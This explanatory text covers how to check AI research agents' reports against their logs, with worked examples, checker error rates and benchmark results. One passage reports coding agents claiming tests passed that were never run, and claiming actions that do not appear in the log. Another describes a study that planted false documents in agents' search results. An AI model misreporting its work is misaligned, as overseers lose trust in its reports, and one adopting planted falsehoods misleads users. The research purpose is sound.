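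The editor has to replace sentence 2, "Buyers wait 12 weeks on average," because page B gives no average. Adding "about" or "possibly" would not fix that. The new sentence is "Some installers report waits of up to 12 weeks," and it keeps the citation to page B.

**Sentence 3: "The subsidy caused the rise."** The editor first tries to open page C again. If it opens and supports the claim, the editor only needs to change the citation from page A to page C. If it still doesn't open, the snippet is the only evidence, and the editor should also reword the sentence to make that clear: "One source attributes the rise to the subsidy, but only a search extract from it was available."

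Sentence 4 of the report is "The scheme began in April 2022." To check the date, the agent searches "When did the heat-pump subsidy begin?" If it finds a reliable page, the editor can keep or correct the date and cite the page. If it finds nothing, the editor checks that no other part of the report depends on the date, then deletes the sentence.

The revised report reads:

> Sales rose 30%, from 40,000 in 2023 to 52,000 in 2024 (page A). Some installers report waits of up to 12 weeks (page B). One source attributes the rise to the subsidy, but only a search extract from it was available (page C).

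All three sentences pass the recheck. Compared with the old text, the new text adds two sales figures and two years, all from page A, and drops "on average" and "April 2022". The user should also get a note that the agent found no start date for the scheme, since the report no longer includes one.

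## Testing the checker before relying on it

All three sentences of the revised heat-pump report passed the recheck, but that result is only as good as the checker. A checker can miss an unsupported claim, or it can raise a false flag on a supported one. To find out how often each happens, a tester needs claims with known verdicts and can then calculate two rates:

- the catch rate c, which is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags
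- the false-flag rate f, which is the share of supported claims that it flags.

A single accuracy figure can hide how often a checker rejects supported claims and how often it accepts unsupported ones, so choosing by accuracy can mean choosing a checker that misses most errors. *DeepFact* (Huang et al.) tested several open-web checkers on 621 claims from research reports, about six in ten of them supported. SAFE, which looks up each fact with Google, judged 56% of the claims correctly, slightly fewer than if it had approved every claim, and rejected 59% of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher, a research agent used as a checker, judged 69% correctly. It rejected only 1% of the supported claims but, based on the published figures, accepted about seven in ten of the unsupported ones.

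### Planting errors

Real errors are hard to use for testing a checker. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes them as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label, and instead builds its test set by altering correct text. Planting errors this way also means the tester knows exactly where each one is.

Huang and colleagues planted errors in real sentences from research reports, using a list of failures they had seen in a pilot study. Some errors involved the source, such as an invented reference. Others reversed cause and effect, merged two facts or dropped a qualifier. They only had to confirm that each change made the sentence wrong, which is much quicker than verifying a claim from scratch. They also included supported claims with a narrow scope, such as a single statistic. Without those, a checker that flagged everything would get a perfect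 score.

For a log check, a tester could change claim 1 of the heat-pump report to "Sales rose 40%", move its citation to page B, or delete the sales figures from a copy of the log. Deleting the figures leaves claim 1 unsupported without changing the report, so a checker that still approves it may be relying on its own memory. The checker should have read-only access during such tests, like the audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which write their own files to a separate folder.

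*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models that judge research agents. The test set has 472 pairs, each made up of an original and a copy with one planted error. The error is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, in its use of tools in 132 and in the final report in 200. Most edits are small, such as swapping two citation numbers or changing "selenate" to "selenite" in a sentence about fertiliser. Two annotators confirmed that each copy had the intended error and that the original didn't.

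Fourteen models then scored both versions, and a model succeeded only if it scored the original higher. The highest success rates were 45.7% for reasoning errors (GPT-OSS-120B), 54.5% for tool errors and 47.5% for errors in reports (both GPT-5.3-Codex). Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 51.9%, on the tool errors most like those in a log check, where a claim had the wrong source or none.

These figures look no better than a coin toss partly because the test counts a tie as a failure. The models were also marking general quality, including coherence and how much specific information the text contained, so one changed word in a long report may not affect the mark at all. When GPT-5.4 scored one step at a time instead of the whole trajectory, its success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37% to 56%. Scoring reports in parts raised its success rate from 38% to 55%. These gains are a good argument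 for checking claims individually, but they don't show how often a checker would miss an unsupported claim when given the relevant passages and asked directly whether they support it.

Planted errors also differ from the ones agents make. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for hallucination detectors, distinguishes natural errors from synthetic ones and warns that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. It also describes an intermediate approach, in which the tester makes errors more likely but lets the model produce them. The PsiloQA dataset, for example, uses answers that models gave without the text they needed. A tester could similarly block some pages during a research agent's run, though someone would still have to label what the agent wrote.

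### Having two people label real runs

Labeling the claims of an ordinary run avoids this problem, because all the errors are the agent's own. Usually two people work independently, and their agreement shows how clear the task is. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of claims on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of verdicts at random. Suppose both call 90% of the claims supported. They would then agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so agreement on 97% gives a kappa of about 0.83.

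Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science and experience in fact-checking audited DeepHalluBench's evaluation method. In each round, they labeled the 20 trajectories (about 8,800 units) separately, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Discrepancies fell from 71% of units to 46% and then 4%, and Zhan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for the audit.

The agreed labels were then used both to repair the system and to measure the improvement, so the 4% doesn't show how well the system would do on a new run. A fairer test would use trajectories set aside until after the last repair.

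The audit also didn't check whether the retrieved passages supported each claim, and those verdicts matter most here. The annotators checked the parser, the splitting of claims, the verdicts on the agent's actions and the links between errors. They spent only 10 to 20 seconds on each unit, which would hardly have been enough time to check the passages too.

Even the 4% is hard to interpret. The audit rates a trajectory "clean" if it has no critical errors and at most five minor discrepancies, and the system reached this level after the third round. But 4% of about 440 units is about 18 discrepancies per trajectory, enough for the audit's lowest rating. Perhaps the annotators reviewed fewer units in the last round.

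In real runs, false flags are much easier to count than misses. Reviewers already read the flagged claims, but missed errors are among the claims that passed, which nobody would normally check. The tester therefore has to label a random sample of the passed claims too, and the sample must be large if errors are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews from a machine-learning conference with the papers under review and found only 20 hallucinations. If a checker caught 17 of those 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

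### How often the experts are wrong

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. Huang and colleagues measured how often experts make mistakes by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they had to label.

The experts were PhD-level specialists, each with at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Each proposed six research questions in their own field, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they labeled were hidden tests. The experts knew about the tests and knew they had to pass them to be paid in full.

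Working alone, the experts labeled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They would have scored 84% by calling every claim unsupported, because 120 of the 143 claims had a planted error. They got 56 claims wrong, and at most 23 of those had no planted error. If the score counted any verdict other than "supported" as correct for a planted error, the experts accepted at least 33 of the 120 claims with planted errors.

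In the next three rounds, the experts judged disputes instead of labeling from scratch. An agent checked the claims and had to provide evidence and reasoning wherever it disagreed with the current label. The expert then decided whether the agent's case was stronger than the existing one. With a stronger agent in each round, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

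In the first of these rounds, the experts corrected 32 of their own mistakes after reading the agent's case when the agent was right. When the agent was wrong, they kept 19 correct labels and gave up only 4. The expert and the agent were both wrong on another 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of them. When the person and the checker make the same error, they don't disagree, so the error can remain until a better checker catches it.

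It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the agents' evidence and how much from the extra time, because no comparison group of experts rechecked the claims without that evidence. The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, but the three rounds of disputes accounted for only about a third of the experts' time on the test claims. Huang and colleagues also estimated from the recorded decisions that judging a random three quarters of the disputes would have given 89.5% accuracy.

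Annotators in a log check should make fewer mistakes than these experts, because they judge claims against a fixed set of passages rather than the whole scientific literature. But the task can still be difficult, as the annotators of VeriTrail's news dataset also worked from fixed articles and their agreement was only 0.49. It is worth hiding a few claims with known labels in any set that people label, and having the annotators judge the checker's objections before treating their labels as final.

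### Public datasets as a stand-in

Testing a checker on a public fact-checking dataset takes the least work because someone else has already labeled the claims. Zhan and colleagues used FEVER and SciFact-Open to test their support verdicts. Poor results on such a dataset are a good reason to reject a checker, but one that does well may still do badly on an agent's log, where the evidence for one claim may be spread over several pages. The four conventional fact-checkers in *DeepFact*, designed mainly for simple facts, were right about only 53% to 59% of claims from research reports.

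The labels can also be wrong. When Huang and colleagues ran their own checker on SciFact, it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. They then reviewed the disagreements, blamed many of them on the dataset, and raised the estimated accuracy to 94.7%. On another dataset, Factcheck-Bench, the estimate rose from 82% to 93%. Reviewing only the disagreements favours the checker, since it misses cases where the checker and the label are both wrong. Even so, a difference of a few points between two checkers on such a dataset may be due more to errors in the labels than to the checkers.

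Older public datasets are another problem, because a model may have seen them during training. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* generates new test cases to reduce this risk. A tester can do the same by planting errors in recent reports.

### How many flags to expect

Error rates are easier to use when converted to numbers of claims. VeriTrail, for example, has a setting q, the number of consecutive failed rounds after which it stops checking a claim. A higher q makes it more lenient. On book summaries, Metropolitansky and Larson measured a catch rate of 86.5% and a false-flag rate of 17.2% with q = 1, compared with 70.8% and 3.6% with q = 3.

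Suppose that a report has 300 claims and 30 of them are unsupported:

- With q = 1, VeriTrail catches 0.865 × 30 ≈ 26 of the 30 and raises 0.172 × 270 ≈ 46 false flags.
- With q = 3, it catches 0.708 × 30 ≈ 21 and raises 0.036 × 270 ≈ 10 false flags.

A reviewer can't tell in advance which flags are false, so they have to check all 72 flagged claims in the first case and all 31 in the second. At five minutes each, that takes 6 hours and a little over 2.5 hours, respectively. The stricter setting finds about 5 more errors but requires 41 more reviews, or about 9 reviews (45 minutes) for each extra error.

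q = 1 is the better choice if catching an error is worth more than 45 minutes of the reviewer's time. That is likely for a report that will guide medical treatment, but perhaps not for background reading. Checking all 300 claims by hand would find the last 4 errors, but would take about 56 extra reviews for each one. A compromise is to use the strict setting only for the claims that the report's conclusions depend on.

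The answer also depends on the base rate b, the share of claims that are unsupported. The number of extra reviews for each extra error is

1 + ((1 − b) / b) × (f₁ − f₃) / (c₁ − c₃)

where the subscripts stand for q = 1 and q = 3. The table applies this to reports of 300 claims with different base rates.

| Unsupported claims | q = 1: caught / false flags | q = 3: caught / false flags | Extra reviews per extra error |
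|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (2%) | 5 / 51 | 4 / 11 | 43 |
| 30 (10%) | 26 / 46 | 21 / 10 | 9 |
| 90 (30%) | 78 / 36 | 64 / 8 | 3 |

In a careful report with only 6 unsupported claims, more than nine in ten of the strict setting's flags are false, and a reviewer might soon stop taking them seriously. The strict setting is easy to justify for a poor report, because most of its flags are correct. In *DeepFact*, 27% of the test claims without a planted error were unsupported, but the researchers had chosen important and risky claims, so a whole report might have a lower rate.

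The error rates used in these calculations vary from one kind of report to another. On the answers drawn from news articles, VeriTrail with q = 1 had a catch rate of 89.8% and a false-flag rate of 23.8%. At those rates, it would raise 64 false flags instead of 46 in the report with 30 unsupported claims. With q = 3, it would catch only 17 of the 30. The tester should therefore measure the rates on reports like the ones the checker will handle.

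#### Estimating the true error rate

The share of flagged claims is a poor estimate of the share that is unsupported. In the example with 30 unsupported claims, VeriTrail with q = 1 flags 24% of the report, although only 10% is unsupported. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, a judge's raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an older correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If p is the share of claims flagged, the corrected base rate is

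b = (p − f) / (c − f)

For the example, this gives (0.241 − 0.172) / (0.865 − 0.172) ≈ 0.10, the correct rate. But c and f come from a labeled sample, and small errors in them can change the result considerably. If the tester had estimated f as 20% instead of 17.2%, the result would have been 6%. Anyone publishing a corrected rate should therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in c and f.

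### Measuring how easy a report is to check

Reports also differ in how easy they are to check, and Rasheed and colleagues propose the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard to measure this. An independent reviewer should be able to verify a report with far less effort than it took to produce, using only the report, the cited sources and a graph that links each claim to its evidence. The table explains the standard's four measures and applies them to the original heat-pump report.

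| Measure | Definition | Original heat-pump report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source | 3 of 4, because claim 4 has no source |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim | 1 of 3, because only the citation for claim 1 holds up |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports | Undefined, because no two sources conflict |
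| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | Unknown without a timed test |

Coverage and soundness are useful as a pair because an agent can raise its coverage by attaching a link to every sentence, but its soundness will fall if the links don't support the claims. Contradiction transparency is harder to measure because someone first has to find all the conflicts among the sources, including the ones the report ignores. For audit effort, Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind each claim as an easier alternative to timing people. That count could be misleading, since one long, technical page may take longer to check than three short ones.

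Soundness also depends on the checker, because a citation counts as valid if its entailment score exceeds a chosen threshold. If the checker wrongly flags 17% of sound citations, a report whose citations are all sound would score only about 0.83.

The standard's definitions still need work. It doesn't specify when a path is "complete". Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented comparison of two systems. The one with hidden reasoning scores 0.33 for coverage and 0.25 for soundness, and the transparent one scores 1 for both. They explain the 0.25 in one place as one valid citation out of four, and in another as one traceable claim out of four, although the system made only three claims.

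Nobody seems to have published scores on all four measures for a real agent. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, discusses AAR as a diagnostic framework and contrasts it with Agon's own adversarial review. *Scientist One* describes a practical test of a similar standard, which requires every claim in a paper to be traceable to its evidence. The test audited 60 papers from four systems using four integrity checks, and every system used for comparison had at least one failure. The researchers who designed the audit also built a competing system, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

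Audit effort may be the easiest of the AAR measures to start with. The HANSEL user study came close to measuring it by timing people as they checked an agent's answers with two interfaces. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a similar test in which people would review whole manuscripts with and without a record linking claims to evidence. It also recommends using the best existing records as the baseline, because almost any new record would look useful compared with a poor one.

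## What the check finds in real runs, and what it misses

A checker's results on real research agents are easier to interpret once its error rates are known. Zhan and colleagues ran the DeepHalluBench checker on six agents, all working on the same 100 tasks.

### Six agents on difficult tasks

The table gives the share of claims that the checker found unsupported or misattributed, in percent.

| Agent | Unsupported | Misattributed | Total |
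|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 32.0 |
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 22.1 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 27.7 |

Four of the agents had nearly the same total, but their reports need different repairs. OpenAI's agent had the fewest wrong citations but more unsupported claims than any agent except Grok's. Two thirds of the problems in Salesforce's runs were misattributions, which are easier to fix.

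Ordinary questions would probably produce lower rates. To choose the tasks, Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 candidate questions and kept the 75 that gave those agents the most trouble. They created the other 25 by altering a detail, such as a date, so that the question no longer had an answer. Gemini's agent did not recognise any of these altered questions as unanswerable. Salesforce's agent recognised 80% of them, but it also failed every difficult question that did have an answer, so it may just give up easily.

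The rates also cover claims from both the final report and the agents' intermediate summaries, so they aren't error rates for reports alone. Only a claim with a citation can be misattributed, and intermediate claims often have no citation. The share of wrong citations among cited claims is therefore higher than the table suggests.

The checker probably flagged some supported claims as unsupported. If it wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims, which is close to its overall error rate on FEVER, it would add about 4 percentage points to each agent's rate of unsupported claims. The instruction to accept ambiguous cases lowers that rate. With errors of this size, the small differences between agents don't justify a ranking.

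Zhan and colleagues identify the five commercial products only by web pages from 2025, such as the launch page for Grok 3, and give no version numbers. The sixth agent is Salesforce's open-source Enterprise Deep Research. Current versions may do better. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent, it favoured early evidence about as much as before, but that test did not cover the rates in the table.

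### Newer systems

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. They gave the systems 20 ordinary research tasks and compared each sampled sentence with the texts given to the agent that wrote it. They counted a sentence as a mistake if those texts didn't fully support it, if it relied on text that had no citation, or if it lacked citations that it should have carried over.

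In MS-Agent, the agent that assembles the final report made a mistake in 17% of its sentences. The rate was 31% in Nvidia's AI-Q and 93% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model. Agents that summarised one document at a time had lower rates, between 1% and 15%. When AI-Q's search agent summarised all the documents for a query together, its rate was 62%.

In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final report arose in the agent that assembled it. VeriTrail traced most errors to earlier stages, but it checked only for unsupported content. About 69% of the errors made by AI-Q's final agent were citation mistakes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Telling that agent to avoid uncited material raised the share of claims with supporting citations by about 5%, and so did giving it original extracts instead of notes.

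This study used GPT-5-mini as the judge. Its labels matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, so the rates are approximate.

For models with web search, 3% to 13% of citations lead to addresses that never existed, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. This error is the easiest to catch with a complete log, because software can look up every cited address in the list of pages and search results the agent received.

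### Reports written from complete records

Agents also make mistakes when they have all the records they need. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a group of agents that check the proofs in statistics papers. The agents translate each proof into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. A coordinating agent then writes a report from the stored results and reviews, and a separate fact-checking agent compares each statement in the draft with those records.

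The fact-checking agent found 224 problems in the 14 drafts, with between 9 and 25 in each. It classed 133 of them as minor, such as a wrong line number. But 12 drafts had at least one major problem, usually a statement that the records did not support. One draft advised the paper's authors to add an argument for a property they had called "well known", although none of the reviews had suggested this. Another problem was a statement in a draft that it had passed the fact check, written before anyone had made the corrections.

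These counts come from the fact-checking agent itself, which may have flagged correct statements and missed errors. The counts also leave out correct statements, so they don't give an error rate. Still, the procedure is very close to a log check, and the agent found something to correct every time.

### What people found in investment reports

In *DealsFlow*, Tang, Carson and colleagues (2026) had people check reports from a system that helps an investment fund assess start-ups. DealsFlow reads a company's presentation, looks the company up in the official register, runs a fixed set of web searches and writes a report with numbered sources.

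Two reviewers opened the source for each of the 240 cited claims in 20 reports:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 202 | 84.2% |
| Partly supported | 22 | 9.2% |
| Not supported | 10 | 4.2% |
| Source not accessible | 6 | 2.5% |

The reviewers gave the same verdict on 93% of the claims before discussing them (kappa 0.75). But they weren't independent. Both work with the fund that uses the software, and one of the study's authors settled the remaining disagreements.

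A rate of 84% can still leave most reports with an error. Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the reviewers made 29 in total. Of these, 12 toned down a claim that went beyond its source, 8 removed or replaced an unsupported claim, 6 added an important point that the report had left out, and 3 repaired a citation. The analysts spent about 7 minutes per report verifying sources and another 2.4 minutes correcting errors, which together made up half of their time with the software.

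DealsFlow may make fewer citation errors than an agent that searches freely, because it collects and numbers its sources before the model starts writing. The comparison with DeepHalluBench is also loose because DealsFlow's reviewers checked only cited claims in finished reports.

### What coding agents claim to have done

A research report may describe how the agent did its research, for example by naming the databases it searched. There is little direct evidence on how accurate such descriptions are, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a similar case by comparing coding agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions by real developers.

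On average, a message mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions. That is not a fault in itself, because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims. The more serious problem was that some agents claimed results that nothing in the log had produced. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log had no such step.

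Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took 99 claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, checked them against the logs by hand, and found a supporting action for 36. Because of that selection, 36% is not an estimate for all claims. A language model doing the same task accepted 66 of the 99, and the researchers decided not to draw conclusions from its verdicts. A log check should therefore give the judge a strict rule for claims about the agent's own work, such as requiring a logged test run before it accepts that tests passed.

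The further an agent departed from its plan, the more the order of steps in its message resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). A checker that accepted the plan as evidence of what happened could miss these errors.

### False sources that the agent reports faithfully

All the errors so far show up as a mismatch between a report and its evidence, but if the evidence is wrong, there may be no mismatch to find. Suppose page A in the heat-pump example misprints 2024 sales as 52,000 when they were actually 42,000. The true rise is 5%, but "Sales rose 30%" passes the log check because the figures on page A support it. The revised report repeats the misprint by adding the 52,000 figure.

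*Is Deep Research Reliable?* tests how often agents accept false information from a source. The researchers prepared and ran the test in five steps:

1. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model invented a false conclusion, and the researchers confirmed by hand that it was false. One was that a chemistry program had gained a new command that 92% of the relevant research groups were using.
2. The model wrote documents supporting the conclusion. Each had the style of a research paper, news article, blog or social media post, and named a source of high, medium or low standing.
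3. Five models with web search checked every document. Only documents that all five judged misleading stayed in the set, which left 5,933.
4. The researchers added documents to the agents' search results, without publishing anything on the real web.
5. A judge counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. Mentioning or refuting it did not count.

They tested two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. The table gives averages over the six combinations. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the documents looked like papers from prestigious institutions.

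| Misleading documents | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One | 54.7% |
| Up to three | 61.0% |
| Up to five | 58.3% |
| Up to three, from sources of low standing | 46.2% |
| Up to three, in the style of social media posts | 37.5% |
| Up to three, added just before the agent wrote the report | 85.5% |

One document was usually enough to make a report adopt the false conclusion. Its position in the search results made almost no difference, but the timing of its appearance mattered far more. When the documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion. Later research sometimes contradicted or displaced that conclusion, which probably kept the share from being higher.

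Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The documents were supplied as local sources rather than web results, which may have given it more reason to rely on them. The rate fell to 8% when the sources had low standing.

The researchers placed the documents where the agents would find them, so these figures don't estimate how many ordinary reports are false. Without those documents, no report reached the false conclusion. But a log check would pass most of the affected claims, because the agent had read a document that supported them.

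The kind of open-web check tested in *DeepFact* could catch this error. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tests a similar remedy, a refinement agent that searches again for evidence on the important claims.

In DeerFlow, between 60% and 76% of reports had the false conclusion, depending on the model. The refinement agent reduced this to between 20% and 58%, and a prompt telling the original agent to verify its evidence reduced it to between 37% and 57%. Combining the two worked best with two of the models, but with Intern-S1-Pro it left 62% of reports with the false conclusion, more than either defence alone.

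One likely reason is that the refinement agent searched the same collection as the original agent and could find the misleading documents again. An open-web check should therefore ignore pages already in the log and look for independent sources, such as the statistics office's own table of heat-pump sales. This takes at least one new search for each claim, plus reading several pages. Checking only the claims that support the conclusions keeps the work manageable but would miss errors in minor details.

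### True claims that the agent remembered

Suppose the subsidy scheme did begin in April 2022, as sentence 4 of the heat-pump report said. The log check flagged that sentence because no passage gave the date, and the editor deleted it when a new search found nothing. The revised report has therefore lost a correct date, and it contains a wrong sales figure because of the misprint on page A, yet every remaining sentence passes the check.

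DeepHalluBench's checker found 10% to 15% of claims unsupported, but it doesn't test whether those claims are true, so that range is not the rate of false claims.

The DealsFlow software marks each part of an assessment, such as the size of the market, according to whether outside evidence supports it. It found no such evidence for 32 parts, but DealsFlow's reviewers found some for 7 of them. An agent's searches can easily miss good evidence that is on the web.

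The remedy is to search the web for each flagged claim before deleting it. According to Ding and colleagues, the ReportBench benchmark does something similar, checking cited statements against their sources and uncited ones against the web. Searching only for flagged claims takes much less work than checking a whole report. If 10% to 15% of 300 claims are unsupported, the checker needs to look for evidence on only 30 to 45 of them.

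Its result should not replace the original verdict. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, has the judge give one verdict on the citation and another on the fact. The judge may use additional sources to check the fact, but these can't change a failing verdict on the citation. The record for sentence 4 would then show that the date is correct and that the agent had no source for it. The editor could keep the sentence and add a citation.

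### Evidence that the agent read but left out

A log check starts from the claims in the report, so it can't flag a fact that the report omits. DeepHalluBench has a separate measure for relevant evidence that the agent retrieved and then ignored:

1. The checker groups chunks of the retrieved documents into clusters with similar content.
2. It ranks the clusters by their relevance to the parts of the user's question.
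3. It counts a cluster as used if at least one of its chunks supported a claim, and otherwise as ignored.
4. It gives each ignored cluster a penalty.

The penalty is

P = S × N / R

where S is the number of chunks in the cluster, R is its rank (1 is the most relevant), and N is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used. The penalty is therefore highest when the agent ignores a large, relevant cluster and uses less relevant ones. The final score is the sum of the penalties divided by the approximate sum for the worst case, in which the agent ignores the most relevant clusters and uses the rest.

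For example, suppose that a larger heat-pump run produced these four clusters:

| Rank | Subject | Chunks | Used? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales figures | 2 | Yes | None |
| 2 | A forecast of falling sales | 3 | No | 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 |
| 3 | Waiting times | 2 | Yes | None |
| 4 | The subsidy | 1 | Yes | None |

In the worst case with one ignored cluster, the agent would leave out the sales figures and use the other three, for a penalty of 2 × 3 / 1 = 6. The score is therefore 3 / 6 = 0.5.

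The six agents' scores ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce to 0.48 for Grok. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Salesforce's agent did well because it retrieved a narrower range of material and so had less to overlook. The agents tended to use what they found early and neglect later results, even when those were better. They were also more likely to ignore information that few passages mentioned, so a warning that appears in only one source is easy to lose. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters in each run, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones.

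The score can't show whether an omission matters. A good report leaves out most of what its author read, and a cluster may be relevant to the question without changing the answer. Omitting the forecast would be harmless in a report on past sales but a serious mistake in advice to an installer about whether to hire more staff.

People can make that judgment. DealsFlow's reviewers listed 9 important issues that the 20 reports didn't mention, although it is unclear how many of them the software had found and left out. The added check would show a reviewer the highest-ranked clusters that the agent ignored, and the reviewer would decide whether any would change a conclusion. Small models can do the grouping and ranking cheaply, so most of the expense is the reviewer's time, which depends on how many clusters they read.

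### Searches that the agent never made

The log can't contain evidence the agent never looked for. DeepHalluBench detects one form of this problem by splitting the user's question into requirements and matching each action to the requirements it addresses. If a user asks for full-time jobs in a certain field and none of the agent's steps address "full-time", the checker counts that requirement as neglected.

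OpenAI's agent neglected 4% of the requirements, Qwen's 11%, Perplexity's 18%, Gemini's 19% and Salesforce's 28%. Grok has no figure because its planning steps weren't visible. Actions based on a misreading of the question or taken in the wrong direction were much rarer, at under 4% for every agent with a score. Some neglected requirements may be false alarms, since an agent can check a condition while reading a page without planning a separate step for it.

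Comparing the question with the log takes only a few model calls, plus a new search for each gap. But it can't detect a missing search that the user had no reason to request. In the heat-pump run, the user may not have known that the subsidy could end soon, so the question would not mention it and the checker would not notice that the agent never looked it up.

For routine research, a fixed list of searches can fill some of these gaps. DealsFlow always searches for the founders, company news, competitors and customers, using at most 10 queries. This keeps the search small, but the list can't adapt to an unusual company.

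The most thorough check is for someone else to research the question without seeing the report. In DealsFlow, an analyst took 45 minutes on average to assess a company from scratch, compared with 19 minutes to read, verify, correct and complete an assessment based on the software's report. Doing both would remove the time saved, so a second assessment makes sense only for important decisions or for an occasional sample of reports.

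### Sound facts joined by a bad inference

Every fact in an argument can have support even when the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a report might say, "Sales rose 30% and some installers report waits of up to 12 weeks, so the country needs more installers." The log supports both facts, but a pump shortage could be causing the waits. If the splitter extracts only the two facts, the argument passes. Even if it extracts the conclusion, a checker might exempt it as the report's own inference, as DEER does.

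She and Wang found a real example in a paper on a statistical sampling method. The paper calls one result "a direct consequence" of an earlier theorem, but the theorem requires a condition that fails in some cases the result covers. A log check could confirm that the paper contains the theorem, yet miss that it doesn't apply in those cases. KAPPA found the gap by following the proof step by step. In a later correction, the paper's authors describe the same gap and show that the result is true after a small change to the condition.

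Checking each step separately also found problems that a single reading missed. On a paper with 12 results, KAPPA classified all 12 correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 9 correctly when it worked as a single agent with Lean, and 10 when it only read the text. But KAPPA took one to three hours and cost $10 to $65 per paper.

Most research reports contain arguments that nobody can translate into Lean. A check that takes less work would have a model list the premises behind each conclusion, then look for a plausible situation where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. For the sentence about installers, one such situation is a shortage of pumps. This check needs about one extra model call per conclusion, and a person should review the result because the model may invent far-fetched objections.

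DealsFlow includes a similar step. After the model scores a company, a second call looks for specific contradictions or implausible claims and can only lower the scores. Adding this call raised the correlation between the scores and the later value of past investments from 0.38 to 0.45. Tang and colleagues caution that any second review might have helped as much, and that the searches could have found information published after the investments.

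### Gaps in the log

Missing pages lead to false flags more often with some software than with others. DealsFlow's first-stage assessment stores the titles and addresses of its sources but not the page text, so anyone reviewing a decision a year later would have to rely on whatever the pages contain by then.

A strict rule can make the problem worse. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) rejects a claim if it can't retrieve the source. In one example, it rejects the claim that an agent had emailed a report because the cited record was unavailable. This is a sensible precaution if the aim is to accept only proven claims, but counting the rejection as an error would attribute a fault in the logging software to the agent.

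A log check should give such claims a separate verdict, such as "could not be checked". *CompareDR* has a category for insufficient material and tells the judge not to treat a failed attempt to get a page as a contradiction. The check should also keep the reason for each rejection, as *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* does, so a person can see whether the evidence was weak or missing.

Before anyone judges the claims, an added software check can test the log for gaps. It can list every address the agent fetched or cited and confirm that the log has either the text or a record of the failed fetch for each one. It can also look for breaks in the step numbering and for subagents without their own record. The check takes seconds and needs no language model, but it can't detect a step that left no trace.

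Storing the missing text would also take up little space. DealsFlow reads at most two pages for each of its 10 searches and cuts each page to 4,000 characters, so the text for one company would come to about 80,000 characters, which is smaller than a typical phone photo. Fetching the pages again later would only allow a link check.
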